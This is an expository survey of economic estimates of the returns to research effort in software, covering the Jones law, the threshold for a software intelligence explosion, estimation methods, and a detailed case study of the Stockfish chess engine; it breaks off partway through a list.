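# Empirical estimates of the returns to research effort in software

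## What the returns to research effort measure, and why one is the threshold

The returns to research effort measure how much more efficient software becomes when more people work on it. Economists write the measure as r, the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles. If r is one, doubling the effort doubles the software's efficiency. If r is two, doubling the effort doubles efficiency twice, making the software four times as efficient.

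The measure, r, comes from growth economics. AI forecasters adopted it because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI software. In the simplest model of that process, progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if r is below one.

Software efficiency, written A, is how much less computing, time or data a program needs than an earlier program to get the same result. Research effort is, in principle, skilled thinking time. Nobody records the hours that a whole field spends thinking, so people who estimate r use a proxy, such as the number of authors, papers, staff or tests run. Much of the uncertainty about r comes from the choice of proxy.

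Estimates of r exist for a handful of fields. Chess engines search through possible moves and pick the most promising. A SAT solver looks for a combination of answers that makes a long logical formula of yes-or-no variables true, or proves that none exists; engineers use such solvers to check chip and program designs. A linear programming solver finds the lowest cost or highest profit within a set of limits, where costs and limits are all simple sums, as when an airline assigns crews to flights. An image classifier, the standard test case in computer vision, labels a picture as, say, "dog" or "truck". In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Language models learn to produce text from very large amounts of it.

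Efficiency means slightly different things across these estimates. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the figures for computer vision measure the computing needed to train a classifier. The figures for reinforcement learning measure how much practice a program needs before it performs well.

### The Jones law of motion

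Most estimates of r rest on one equation. Its origin is Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicted them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied the resulting law to software. With E for research effort, it reads:

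(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, the proportional gain per year. On the right, the constant θ (theta) sets the general pace of the field. The argument depends on the two exponents.

Lambda (λ) measures how much faster progress goes at a given moment when more research effort is applied in parallel. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so twice the researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is one, but only 1.4 times as fast if λ is one half. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) attributes a λ below one to duplication, where some of the added people find what others were about to find anyway.

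Beta (β) measures how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency (A) rises. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate from the same research effort by 2^(−β). If β is zero, progress never gets harder. If β is one, each doubling halves the growth rate.

A β of one has a familiar form. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence, gives a simplified example from farming. US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to about 150. Counted in bushels, progress held steady. Counted in percentages, it slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. People who look at such a record disagree about whether ideas got harder to find, because they disagree about which count matters. The Jones law uses percentages, and constant effort that brings constant absolute gains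 is then the case where β equals one. When β is smaller than that, the absolute gains from constant effort grow over time; when it is larger, they shrink. (Some papers write the same law with another exponent, φ, which equals 1 − β.)

### The immediate effect and the long-run effect

Suppose that effort in a field has been growing steadily, and that the field then doubles its effort overnight and keeps it at twice the old path from then on. The growth rate of efficiency jumps at once, by a factor of 2^λ. Efficiency therefore pulls ahead of where it would have been. But higher efficiency makes further gains harder, so the growth rate sinks back towards its old value. What remains is a higher level of efficiency. The lead stops widening when A^β has risen by the same factor as E^λ, and for a doubling of effort that means A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/β). The ratio in that exponent is the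 returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Two fields with the same r can respond quite differently at first to an increase in effort. Doubling effort immediately doubles the growth rate if λ and β are both one, but raises it by 41% if both are one half. Efficiency ends up twice as high in both cases, but takes longer to get there in the second. If effort grows steadily, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort in the long run.

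Because r is an exponent, differences in it that look modest have large effects. Erdil and colleagues' central estimates are about 0.83 for computer chess, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for SAT solvers, all with considerable margins of error. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that doubling research effort would in the long run multiply efficiency by 1.8 in chess, 2.6 in computer vision and 11 in SAT solving. Quadrupling it would multiply efficiency by about 3, 7 and 128. To double efficiency, chess programmers would need 2.3 times the effort, computer vision researchers 1.6 times and SAT solver developers 1.2 times.

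### Effort added up over the years

Some authors define r with the total of all effort so far, where the Jones law has the effort of the moment. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note on the feedback loops in AI development, takes r to be the number of times that output doubles when cumulative input doubles. The two definitions agree if λ is one. In that case the law rearranges to

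A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × E

and adding up both sides from a starting date 0 to a later date t gives

A(t)^β − A(0)^β = β × θ × (total effort between the two dates)

Once efficiency has risen far above its starting level, the A(0) term hardly matters, and efficiency is proportional to total effort raised to the power 1/β. When λ equals one, 1/β is r, so each doubling of total effort brings r doublings of efficiency.

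With any other λ, the result depends on how the total doubled. If λ and β are both one half, r is one. A team of constant size that works for twice as long ends up with four times the efficiency, because doubling the time doubles the sum and the exponent 1/β is two. Doubling the team's size for the original period only doubles efficiency, because its members get in each other's way. The definitions agree again if effort grows exponentially, since the running total then grows at the same rate as effort.

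### Rising effort and falling research productivity

The most influential evidence that β is above zero comes from outside software. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, and calculates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

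In an earlier version with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) reported that chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971, while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had dropped by a factor of 41. Exceptions to the decline included one of the two measures for cotton. Clancy found broad agreement about such data, and most of the dispute is about what they mean.

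The falling research productivity in these results shows only that β is positive, not that r is low. In the Jones law with λ equal to one, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of A, so for chips β is about 7/35, or 0.2, and r is about 5. Productivity fell so fast there because the industry put in a lot of effort and made a great deal of progress, which used up the easier ideas. For the US economy, Jones puts β at roughly 3, which makes r about a third, and a later re-estimate of r was slightly lower. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r is about fifteen times higher for chips than for the US economy.

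Bloom and colleagues set λ to one partly because economists do not agree on its value. They also suspected that λ depends on how quickly research expands, since doubling a field's research within a year would cause more duplication, and draw in more people with less talent, than a gradual expansion would. The choice of λ matters little for r when effort and progress both grow steadily, because a smaller λ then implies a proportionally smaller β and their ratio does not change. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses this relationship. It treats the evidence on r as more reliable than the evidence on λ and β separately, so it takes r to be 1.25 for software, assumes a λ of 0.4 and divides λ by r to get a β of 0.32.

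### Why one is the threshold

An r of 1 is a threshold only when the software does the research that improves it. When people do the research, a field with an r of 0.9 improves just a little more slowly than a field with an r of 1.1 for the same growth in effort.

Epoch AI derives this in two steps. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a stock of hardware that stays fixed, and let A measure how much research work a given amount of computing yields. Doubling A then doubles the research that the same chips can perform, so effort is proportional to efficiency: E = c × A, where c stands for the stock of hardware. Putting this into the Jones law gives

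(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Efficiency, A, now affects its own growth rate in two ways. A higher A supplies more researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, and leaves harder problems, which lowers it through β. If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above one, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant, so efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, but efficiency keeps rising as a power of time, with each doubling taking longer than the one before.

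A numerical example in Forethought's note shows the same balance without exponents. A system has 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output, of which it reinvests 2, so its inputs grow by 1%. Later it has 400 units of input. If it produces 40 units of output and reinvests 4, growth is still 1%, and r is one. If it produces 80 and reinvests 8, growth rises to 2%. Output has then doubled twice for one doubling of input, so r is two. At 800 units of input, growth reaches 4%.

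The accelerating case has several names. Epoch AI borrows "foom", as opposed to "fizzle", from Ajeya Cotra, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "software-only singularity". A plainer term is software intelligence explosion, meaning that AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats r the same way and adds that progress accelerates only while r remains above one. That condition matters because the equation, taken literally, has A reach infinity within a finite time. Forethought expects r to drop below one as software approaches physical limits, which would make any acceleration the early part of an S-shaped curve.

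The threshold depends on how much research labour a gain in efficiency supplies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. In the paper's model, progress accelerates without further outside inputs if a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt, the absolute gain per year, by more than 1%. In the Jones law, A affects dA/dt directly with an elasticity of 1 − β. It also affects dA/dt through the research that AI systems do, with an elasticity of λ if a 1% gain in efficiency supplies exactly 1% more research labour. The sum, 1 − β + λ, exceeds one when λ exceeds β, which means r is above one. If a 1% gain in efficiency supplied 2% more research labour, the second term would be 2λ, and an r above one half would be enough. The objection that research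 also needs hardware for experiments implies a higher threshold.

### The same r at different speeds

Under these assumptions, the growth rate rises over time if r is above one and falls if r is below one. How quickly it changes depends on the difference between λ and β. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

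The exponents in *GATE*, a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, give an r of 1.25, and each doubling takes about 95% as long as the one before. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.8 give the same r, but each doubling takes only 87% as long. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the pace of progress doubles after a little over nine years in the first case and a little under four in the second. Below the threshold, an r of 0.8 lengthens each doubling by 7% if λ is 0.4 and by 19% if λ is 1. Forecasting how quickly progress would speed up or fade therefore requires separate values for λ and β, but steady growth in effort and efficiency reveals only their ratio.

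## How the returns are estimated from records of effort and progress

Since r is the ratio of λ to β, a record of steady growth is enough for a first estimate. Anything more, such as a margin of error or separate values for λ and β, requires more data or more assumptions. Erdil and colleagues survey four methods. The simplest needs only two average growth rates. Linear regression and maximum likelihood need a series of measurements, because the Jones law has three unknowns (θ, λ and β) and random variation adds at least a fourth. Bayesian updating can use a single growth rate, because it adds assumptions about which values are plausible.

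### Dividing one growth rate by the other

Suppose that effort and efficiency have both grown exponentially for a long time, at rates g_E and g_A. The left-hand side of the Jones law, the growth rate of A, is then constant, so the right-hand side, θ × A^(−β) × E^λ, must be constant too. The logarithm of the right-hand side changes by λ × g_E − β × g_A per year. Setting this to zero gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

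The growth-rate ratio estimates the returns to research effort, r, by dividing the growth rate of a field's efficiency by the growth rate of its research effort. If efficiency grows by 30% a year and effort by 20%, r is 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues still used this method in September 2026. They assumed that the efficiency of AI training and the research inputs behind it both triple each year, which makes r about one.

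The same calculation shows what happens when growth is not steady. The growth rate of efficiency then changes, in proportional terms, by λ × g_E − β × g_A per year, and rearranging gives

g_A / g_E = r − (proportional change in g_A per year) / (β × g_E)

The ratio is therefore too high while progress is slowing down and too low while it is speeding up. For a given slowdown, the error is larger when β is small. The error also lasts longer when λ is small, because the growth rate of efficiency approaches its long-run value at a rate of λ × g_E. If effort grows by 20% a year, most of the gap closes within five years when λ is one and within 25 years when λ is 0.2.

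Suppose r is exactly one in some field, and effort grows by 20% a year for a decade. Efficiency starts out growing by 60% a year because the early gains are easy. If λ and β are both one, efficiency grows by an average of 30% a year over the decade, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is 1.5. If both are 0.2, the average is 45% and the ratio is 2.3. If efficiency had started out growing by only 5% a year, the ratio would have been about 0.5 with λ and β at one, and about 0.3 with both at 0.2. Someone who knew only the averages could not tell that r was one in all four cases.

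Erdil and colleagues prove that if effort rises continuously, the ratio of the average growth rates approaches r as λ becomes large, even if neither series is exponential. With a large λ, the latest and largest efforts account for almost all the accumulated progress, so the starting point hardly matters. But duplication of work lowers λ, and a λ below one is far from that limit. In computer chess, where they estimate a λ of about 0.4, the growth-rate ratio is nearly three times their more careful estimate.

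A researcher who already knows λ can get a better estimate of β by summing E^λ over the years and solving the Jones law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* uses a rougher version of this method, which sets λ to one and compares the fall in research productivity with the rise in efficiency. For the US economy, this approximation changes β by only a few percent, because it compares ten-year averages from periods many decades apart. Erdil and colleagues still advise against ever using it, since the exact solution needs no more data.

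### Regression on logarithms

A longer record makes it possible to estimate λ and β separately. Taking logarithms turns the Jones law into a linear equation:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β × log A + λ × log E + error

To estimate λ and β, a researcher splits the record into intervals and calculates each interval's efficiency growth rate, starting efficiency and average effort. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, then finds the λ and β that minimize the sum of squared errors. Comparing intervals with similar efficiency but different effort helps estimate λ, while comparing intervals with similar effort but different efficiency helps estimate β.

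The equation is an approximation that requires short intervals, because progress over an interval depends on the sum of E^λ, while the regression uses the average of E. The approximation becomes inaccurate if effort varies a lot within the interval.

Efficiency must also rise in every interval, because the regression uses the logarithm of its growth rate, which has no finite real value when growth is zero or negative. A few years with almost no growth can still dominate the fit, since on a logarithmic scale 0.01% growth is as far below 1% as 100% is above it. Lengthening the intervals until each one shows some progress avoids the problem, but it conflicts with the need for short intervals, and Erdil and colleagues consider it unprincipled.

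### Maximum likelihood with a random law

Erdil and colleagues' own contribution is to add chance to the Jones law. In this law, A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to E^λ, so if E^λ doubles, the field gets through two years' worth of research in one.

In the random version, the gain from each unit of this research time has up to three parts. The drift is the average gain. The noise is small fluctuations in both directions, so measured efficiency can sometimes fall. Jumps are rare, large gains, such as the one the chess engine Stockfish made in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. A jump of that size would be practically impossible if gains followed a bell curve, and leaving jumps out of the model can bias the estimates of λ and β. For chess, Erdil and colleagues therefore used a family of distributions in which very large gains are uncommon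 but possible.

Given values for λ, β, θ and the size of the noise, such a model gives the probability of the recorded series. Maximum likelihood picks the values that maximize this probability. Erdil and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in these values with a bootstrap, repeating the fit 100 times on resampled data and looking at how much the results vary.

With plenty of data and a good model, this is the most accurate of the four methods. Unlike regression on logarithms, it can handle setbacks and sudden leaps. Its weakness is that the noise must be specified, with little guidance from theory. One version assumes that researchers who work at the same time have independent luck, while another assumes that they share good and bad periods. The equations differ in a single term, yet Erdil and colleagues found that the choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. If the noise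 is wrongly specified, even a very long record may lead to the wrong answer, so they sometimes prefer the cruder regression. Both methods also take effort as given, although promising fields attract more of it.

### Bayesian updating on a single growth rate

Most software fields have no long series of measurements. They typically have a single figure, such as an average doubling time for efficiency over a decade or two, which is not enough to determine three unknowns and the size of the noise.

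A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value before the data come in. It then raises the probability of values that predict the data well and lowers the rest. For λ and β, Erdil and colleagues chose the half-Cauchy distribution, whose density for positive x is

p(x) = 2 / (π × (1 + x²))

This prior has a median of one and a very long tail, with 5% of the probability below 0.08 and 5% above 12.7. The two priors imply a prior for r, the ratio of λ to β. Its median is also one, so values above and below the threshold of one are equally likely. Its central 90% runs from 0.027 to 37.5, so the upper end is about 1,400 times the lower.

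The observed growth rate makes many of these values implausible. An r of 30 would usually imply far more progress than the field has made, and an r of 0.03 far less. For computer vision, the update narrows the 90% range for r to between 0.8 and 2.4. It adds information almost only about the ratio of the two exponents, which individually remain uncertain, with λ between 0.3 and 6 and β between 0.2 and 4.

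### How far the prior decides the answer

It is surprising that one number can narrow the range so much. Part of the explanation lies in the prior for θ, which sets the pace of progress. Its value depends on the units of time, so Erdil and colleagues had to choose a time scale before they could assign a prior to it. They chose one that makes joint exponential growth of effort and efficiency the typical outcome, because they see that pattern in many fields. In effect, they assume that efficiency starts out growing at a rate of

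s × r × g_E

Here r × g_E is the long-run growth rate that the Jones law implies, and s is a multiplier with its own half-Cauchy prior (plus a correction that keeps efficiency above zero).

The consequence is easiest to see without noise. Measure A and E as multiples of their starting values, and let effort grow exponentially. The solution of the Jones law then simplifies to

A^β − 1 = s × (E^λ − 1)

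If s is one, A^β equals E^λ, so r is exactly the growth-rate ratio for any λ and β. The prior is therefore built around the simplest of the four methods.

The half-Cauchy distribution for s still allows a wide range of values for r. Suppose that effort has risen tenfold and efficiency a hundredfold, so that the growth-rate ratio is two, and that λ is one. Then r is 1.4 if s is 3, and 3.3 if s is one third. The distribution puts about 60% of its probability between those two values of s. The choice of s matters less as growth accumulates, because a fixed factor of three becomes small relative to a large A^β.

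The medians after the update, with the growth-rate ratios in brackets, are 1.44 (1.45) for computer vision, 1.58 (1.66) for reinforcement learning, 3.5 (4.2) for SAT solvers and 1.08 (1.51) for linear programming. Each median lies between its growth-rate ratio and the prior median of one. In computer vision, where the reported doubling time implies that efficiency rose about 10,000-fold, the median practically equals the ratio. In linear programming, where efficiency rose only ninefold, the median is most of the way back to one. The medians are therefore hardly independent evidence that the growth-rate ratios are right, though the Bayesian method does add a range around them.

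Erdil and colleagues concede that the choice of time scale has a significant effect. When the data consist of a single growth rate, they write, progress much slower than the chosen scale tends to shift the estimate towards a low r, because the slowness is attributed partly to diminishing returns. They report results for only one time scale, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also concede that they have too little data to check whether the model fits, and that their ranges do not capture all the uncertainty.

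They still prefer the Bayesian method to the growth-rate ratio, which relies on the same law and gives no range. That is a fair reason to report the ranges, but they are still too narrow. If the growth-rate ratio for computer vision were too high by the same factor as in chess, the true r would be about 0.5, well outside the 90% range.

### A warning from US productivity

More data do not always improve the estimate. Erdil and colleagues tested how much can be learned from a long record by using one of the longest, that of the US economy. Efficiency here means total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Effort is the effective number of researchers, which Bloom and colleagues calculate from spending and wages. Both series have 67 annual values, from 1948 to 2014.

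Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and effort by 5.15%, so the growth-rate ratio is 0.27. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one and estimated β at about 3.1, which gives an r of 0.32. Regression on logarithms cannot be used here because productivity fell in some years, including between 1976 and 1983. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted the random law without jumps by maximum likelihood and got an r of about 0.25.

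The three figures for r are close, but the exponents behind them are very uncertain. Erdil and colleagues' best fit has a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, and a β of 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5. The uncertainty comes from collinearity between the two explanatory variables, effort and productivity. Both rose fairly smoothly, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.974. Separating λ from β would require periods with high effort and low productivity, or the reverse, and the record contains almost none. A high λ with a high β therefore fits about as well as a low λ with a low β.

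As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between the two series multiplies the effective sample size for estimating the exponents separately by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.974, that factor is about 0.05, so 67 yearly values carry roughly as much information as three uncorrelated ones. Recording productivity every month would not help much if the two series still rose together, but a sudden cut or surge in research would help.

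Forecasters who need both exponents have to assume a value for one of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes λ for the whole economy as hard to separate from β. It assumes a λ of 3/4 and uses a β of 2.4, which gives an r of 0.31, almost the same as a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1 would give. For software, *GATE* allows for about tenfold uncertainty in β.

Collinearity also makes it hard to show that effort matters at all. If λ is zero, the amount of research has no influence on productivity, and r is zero too. Erdil and colleagues compared the best fit overall with the best fit when λ is fixed at zero. If effort had no influence, allowing λ to vary would improve the fit at least this much by chance about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). By the usual 5% standard, we cannot rule out that effort has no effect. In the bootstrap, 6 of the 100 fits had a negative λ, which would mean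 that more research slows progress. Those fits raise the standard error of r to 17. Without them, the standard error is 0.06 and the median r is 0.25.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of effort influences productivity. Anyone who believes on other grounds that λ is well above zero can trust the estimate of r and the finding that ideas are getting harder to find, but the data give doubters little reason to change their minds. The test is also weak evidence against an effect, because a λ of one lies well within a standard error of the best fit, and a test with an effective sample of three could easily miss an effect of that size.

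### Doubts about the count of researchers

One possible reason for such a weak link is that the effort series counts the wrong thing. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, had already made that criticism, mainly about computer chips. Guzey and colleagues showed how a few assumptions could erase the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed for each doubling of chip density:

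- Leaving out firms' research outside semiconductors cuts the factor from 18 to 8, a figure that Bloom and colleagues also report.
- If half of the remaining work concerns products such as sensors and solar cells, where density matters little, the factor falls to 4.
- If the most gifted engineers have moved to software and the average researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, it falls to 1.
- If older and more bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard, it falls to one half, and ideas have become easier to find.

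Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise to show that the estimate is fragile, and they find it implausible that the effort needed stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues adjust for talent by dividing spending by wages, reasoning that less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues object that pay varies much less than ability. For example, Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.2 times the average for American men with a four-year degree.

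Overcounting the growth of effort makes r too low, because g_E is in the denominator of the growth-rate ratio. For chips, r would be 7 instead of about 5 if effort had actually risen eightfold, and 11 if it had risen fourfold, so correcting for overcounting only moves r further above one. For the US economy, raising r to one would take a far larger correction. Measured effort rose nearly thirtyfold between 1948 and 2014, and the true increase would have to be only about 2.5-fold.

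Guzey and colleagues object even more strongly to productivity as a measure of innovation. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields by 16% and life expectancy by 2.6 years. Productivity also reflects recessions and how well an economy allocates its resources, and it misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. So much unrelated movement could hide a real effect of research, which would also explain the weak result. Estimates for software avoid this problem because they measure how well programs perform.

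In a reply published with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors questioned whether as many researchers of constant quality were really working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) had also tried other measures of effort. To allow for the possibility that graduates have become less highly selected, they let the wage of a skilled worker grow one percentage point a year faster, which lowers β for the US economy to 2.5 and raises r to 0.4. A direct count of full-time researchers in the United States closely tracks their main series, and the fall in research productivity is similar or larger when other countries are included. These checks support the claim that ideas are getting harder to find and leave r for the US economy well below one, but they do not show whether any of the series measures the research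 that raises productivity.

Erdil and colleagues think their result strengthens the criticism, because the effort series did not clearly improve the fit. A clear improvement would have been some evidence that the series measures the right thing. The collinearity weakens this argument, since even a perfect measure of effort might fail the test if it rose as smoothly as productivity did.

They conclude from the episode that researchers should not rely on a measure of effort unless it at least explains progress better than the assumption that effort has no influence. In many fields, no available measure meets that standard. Among the software fields they studied, only computer chess has enough measurements for the test, and its measure of effort passes with a p-value of about 0.004.

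## Computer chess: a decade of frequent measurements

Computer chess has so much data because of Stockfish, a free, open-source program that is one of the strongest chess engines. Its developers publish the strength of each new version and keep a public log of the tests behind it. Erdil and colleagues could therefore fit the Jones law to a long series of measurements, whereas other fields offer only an average growth rate.

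Stockfish also suits the question better than most software, because the argument for a threshold at one is about how much work a program gets out of the computing it runs on. Stockfish's efficiency figures measure this, as the computing it needs to play at a given level, but the figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning do not. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the others, mainly because the data are better.

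### Two public series

The efficiency series has about 255 readings between 2013 and 2024, or roughly two a month. The readings are differences in Elo, the rating scale that chess players use, measured in matches between a recent version of Stockfish and an older one. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the points, with a draw counting as half a point.

The effort series is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, which runs them on volunteers' computers. A developer submits a version of the program with a change, such as a different way to judge the king's safety. The volunteers' computers then play it against the current version until the results show whether the change helps.

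### From playing strength to efficiency

Elo cannot serve as A directly. The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage gain in Elo has no meaning, and the Jones law is about percentages. But an engine also plays better when it has more time to think, which makes it possible to express a gain in strength as a multiple of computing time. Erdil and colleagues use a rule from Stockfish's developers for how much strength extra time brings:

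efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

Under this rule, doubling the time a program has to play adds about 99 Elo (142.987 × ln 2). A version 99 points stronger than its predecessor can therefore play as well as it in half the time, and one 198 points stronger can do so in a quarter of the time.

### What the fit shows

Erdil and colleagues fitted the random version of the Jones law by maximum likelihood and estimated β at 0.476 (standard error 0.066) and λ at 0.392 (0.079). The growth model *GATE* uses this λ, rounded to 0.4. With these estimates, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31% at first, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%. The estimated returns to research effort, r, are 0.825 (standard error 0.15).

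The estimate is below the threshold of one by only slightly more than one standard error, and a conventional 95% range runs from about 0.53 to 1.12. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion, provided that AI research resembles improving chess engines.

Unlike the US productivity data, the chess data allow separate estimates of λ and β, because tests and efficiency did not rise in step. They also provide some evidence that effort matters (p = 0.004).

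Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests helps to predict later progress. They fitted two models to the first 80% of the readings, one with λ free and one with λ fixed at zero, which assumes that effort has no effect. They then compared the probability each model gave to the remaining 20%. The model with λ free did better by 2.79 nats, meaning that it gave the later readings about 16 times (e^2.79) the probability. Spread over some fifty readings, this is an advantage of only about 6% per reading. Erdil and colleagues call the advantage slight and warn that a different specification could overturn the finding.

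### The jump of 2020

The largest single gain in the record came in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions instead of rules that its programmers had written and tuned. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), an economics paper on how better engines affected human play, dates the first official release with the network, Stockfish 12, to September 2020 and puts it about 130 Elo above Stockfish 11. By the conversion rule, that is a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, equal to Stockfish's average gain over 20 months.

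To allow for such jumps, Erdil and colleagues used stable distributions. The parameter α sets how common extreme values are. At its maximum of two, the distribution is a bell curve, and lower values make jumps more frequent. The researchers also set the skew to its maximum so that jumps can only go upwards. They could then attribute most of the 2020 gain to luck, but jumps of that size were still rare when they simulated the fitted model.

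To test the model, they also deliberately split the readings so that the jump fell in the first 80%. With an earlier split, both models would have estimated α to be close to two from a record without jumps, and the comparison would have depended on which one happened to assign slightly more probability to a jump. The choice is sensible, but it means the margin of 2.79 nats comes from a split chosen after looking at the data.

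Treating the jump as luck leaves out where the idea came from. In late 2017 AlphaZero, a neural-network program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The match showed Stockfish's developers that neural networks could evaluate positions better than their own rules, but the Fishtest log includes none of the work behind AlphaZero. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge the general problem of deciding whose work to count. For chess engines, one could defend a narrow measure, such as the people working on the leading engines, or a broad one, such as everyone who works on game-playing programs. A narrow measure can grow much faster when a field is young, because it starts from a lower base.

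### Why the simple ratio is nearly three times as high

Over the whole record, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. The ratio of these growth rates is about 2.4, whereas the fitted r is 0.825.

The ratio and the fitted r differ because Stockfish's progress was not steady. With an r of 0.825, tests that grow by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish's efficiency grew nearly three times as fast, which in the fitted model is because of easy gains in the early years. If tests had grown smoothly for ten years and efficiency had still grown by an average of 55% a year, the fitted exponents imply that Stockfish's gains would have slowed from about 235 Elo points a year to about 42. The ratio averages over this slowdown, while the fit uses it to estimate β. Because λ is small, the excess over the long-run growth rate takes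 roughly eight years to halve, so a decade of data is too short for the ratio to settle near r.

This is a serious problem for fields where only the ratio is available. In chess, the ratio is too high by a factor of 2.9. Dividing the ratios of the other four software fields by the same factor would leave only SAT solvers above one. But there is no reason to expect the same factor in other fields, and a single average growth rate cannot show whether progress was slowing down or speeding up.

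### How much Elo a doubling is worth

The fitted value has a weakness of its own in the conversion from Elo to efficiency. If a doubling of computing time is worth fewer than 99 Elo, the same record of ratings contains more doublings of efficiency. In the Jones law, this divides β by the same factor by which it multiplies the number of doublings, and it leaves λ alone. The estimate of r is therefore inversely proportional to the assumed value of a doubling:

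r = 82 / (Elo per doubling)

The threshold of r = 1 corresponds to 82 Elo per doubling of computing power, and several published figures are lower. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), a study of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo, or 73 per doubling, which would make r 1.12. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had expected 200 Elo per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling.

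Elo ratings from matches between versions of the same engine are on a different scale from ratings on lists that compare many engines, and they exaggerate the gains. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compares Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, released about eight years later. The Stockfish project's own tests put the two versions 631 Elo apart, but an independent list that compares many engines put them only 379 apart. Hippke also measured the difference in efficiency directly, by giving Stockfish 3 more time until it matched Stockfish 13. It needed about 32 times as much computing, with a range of 30 to 35.

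The 32-fold efficiency gain that Hippke measured is five doublings. Each doubling is worth 76 Elo on the independent scale, close to the historical figures, and 126 Elo on Stockfish's own scale, which Erdil and colleagues use. Their rule converts 631 Elo into an 82-fold efficiency gain, more than twice what Hippke measured. If this overestimate was uniform over the whole record, r is about 0.65.

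Hippke's measurement is not precise enough to replace the published estimate. His games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the factor might be different in slower games. The value of a doubling also falls as the amount of computing grows. In a discussion of the experiments, Hippke put it at about 300 Elo for an engine with very little computing and about 30 after ten doublings. In one test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), halving the thinking time lowered the rating by only 14 Elo. If a doubling added less Elo at the end of Stockfish's record than at the start, a fixed conversion makes progress appear to slow down more than it did, and the estimate of r is too low. These errors work in opposite directions, and either could be larger than the published standard error of 0.15, which was calculated as if the conversion were exact.

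### Better software or software for faster computers

Some gains in efficiency exist only on fast machines. For a problem of size N, one program might need 100 × N steps and another N² steps. The second is faster for problems smaller than 100, and the first for larger ones. Programmers who get faster computers and take on larger problems will switch to the first program. A comparison on large problems will then show a big improvement, even though the new program is slower on the old problems.

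Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes for an experiment that would separate the two kinds of progress. It takes an old engine and a new one, each designed for the machines of its time, and makes two comparisons:

- On the old hardware, how much less computing does the new engine need to match the old one? This measures improvement at the task for which programmers designed the old engine.
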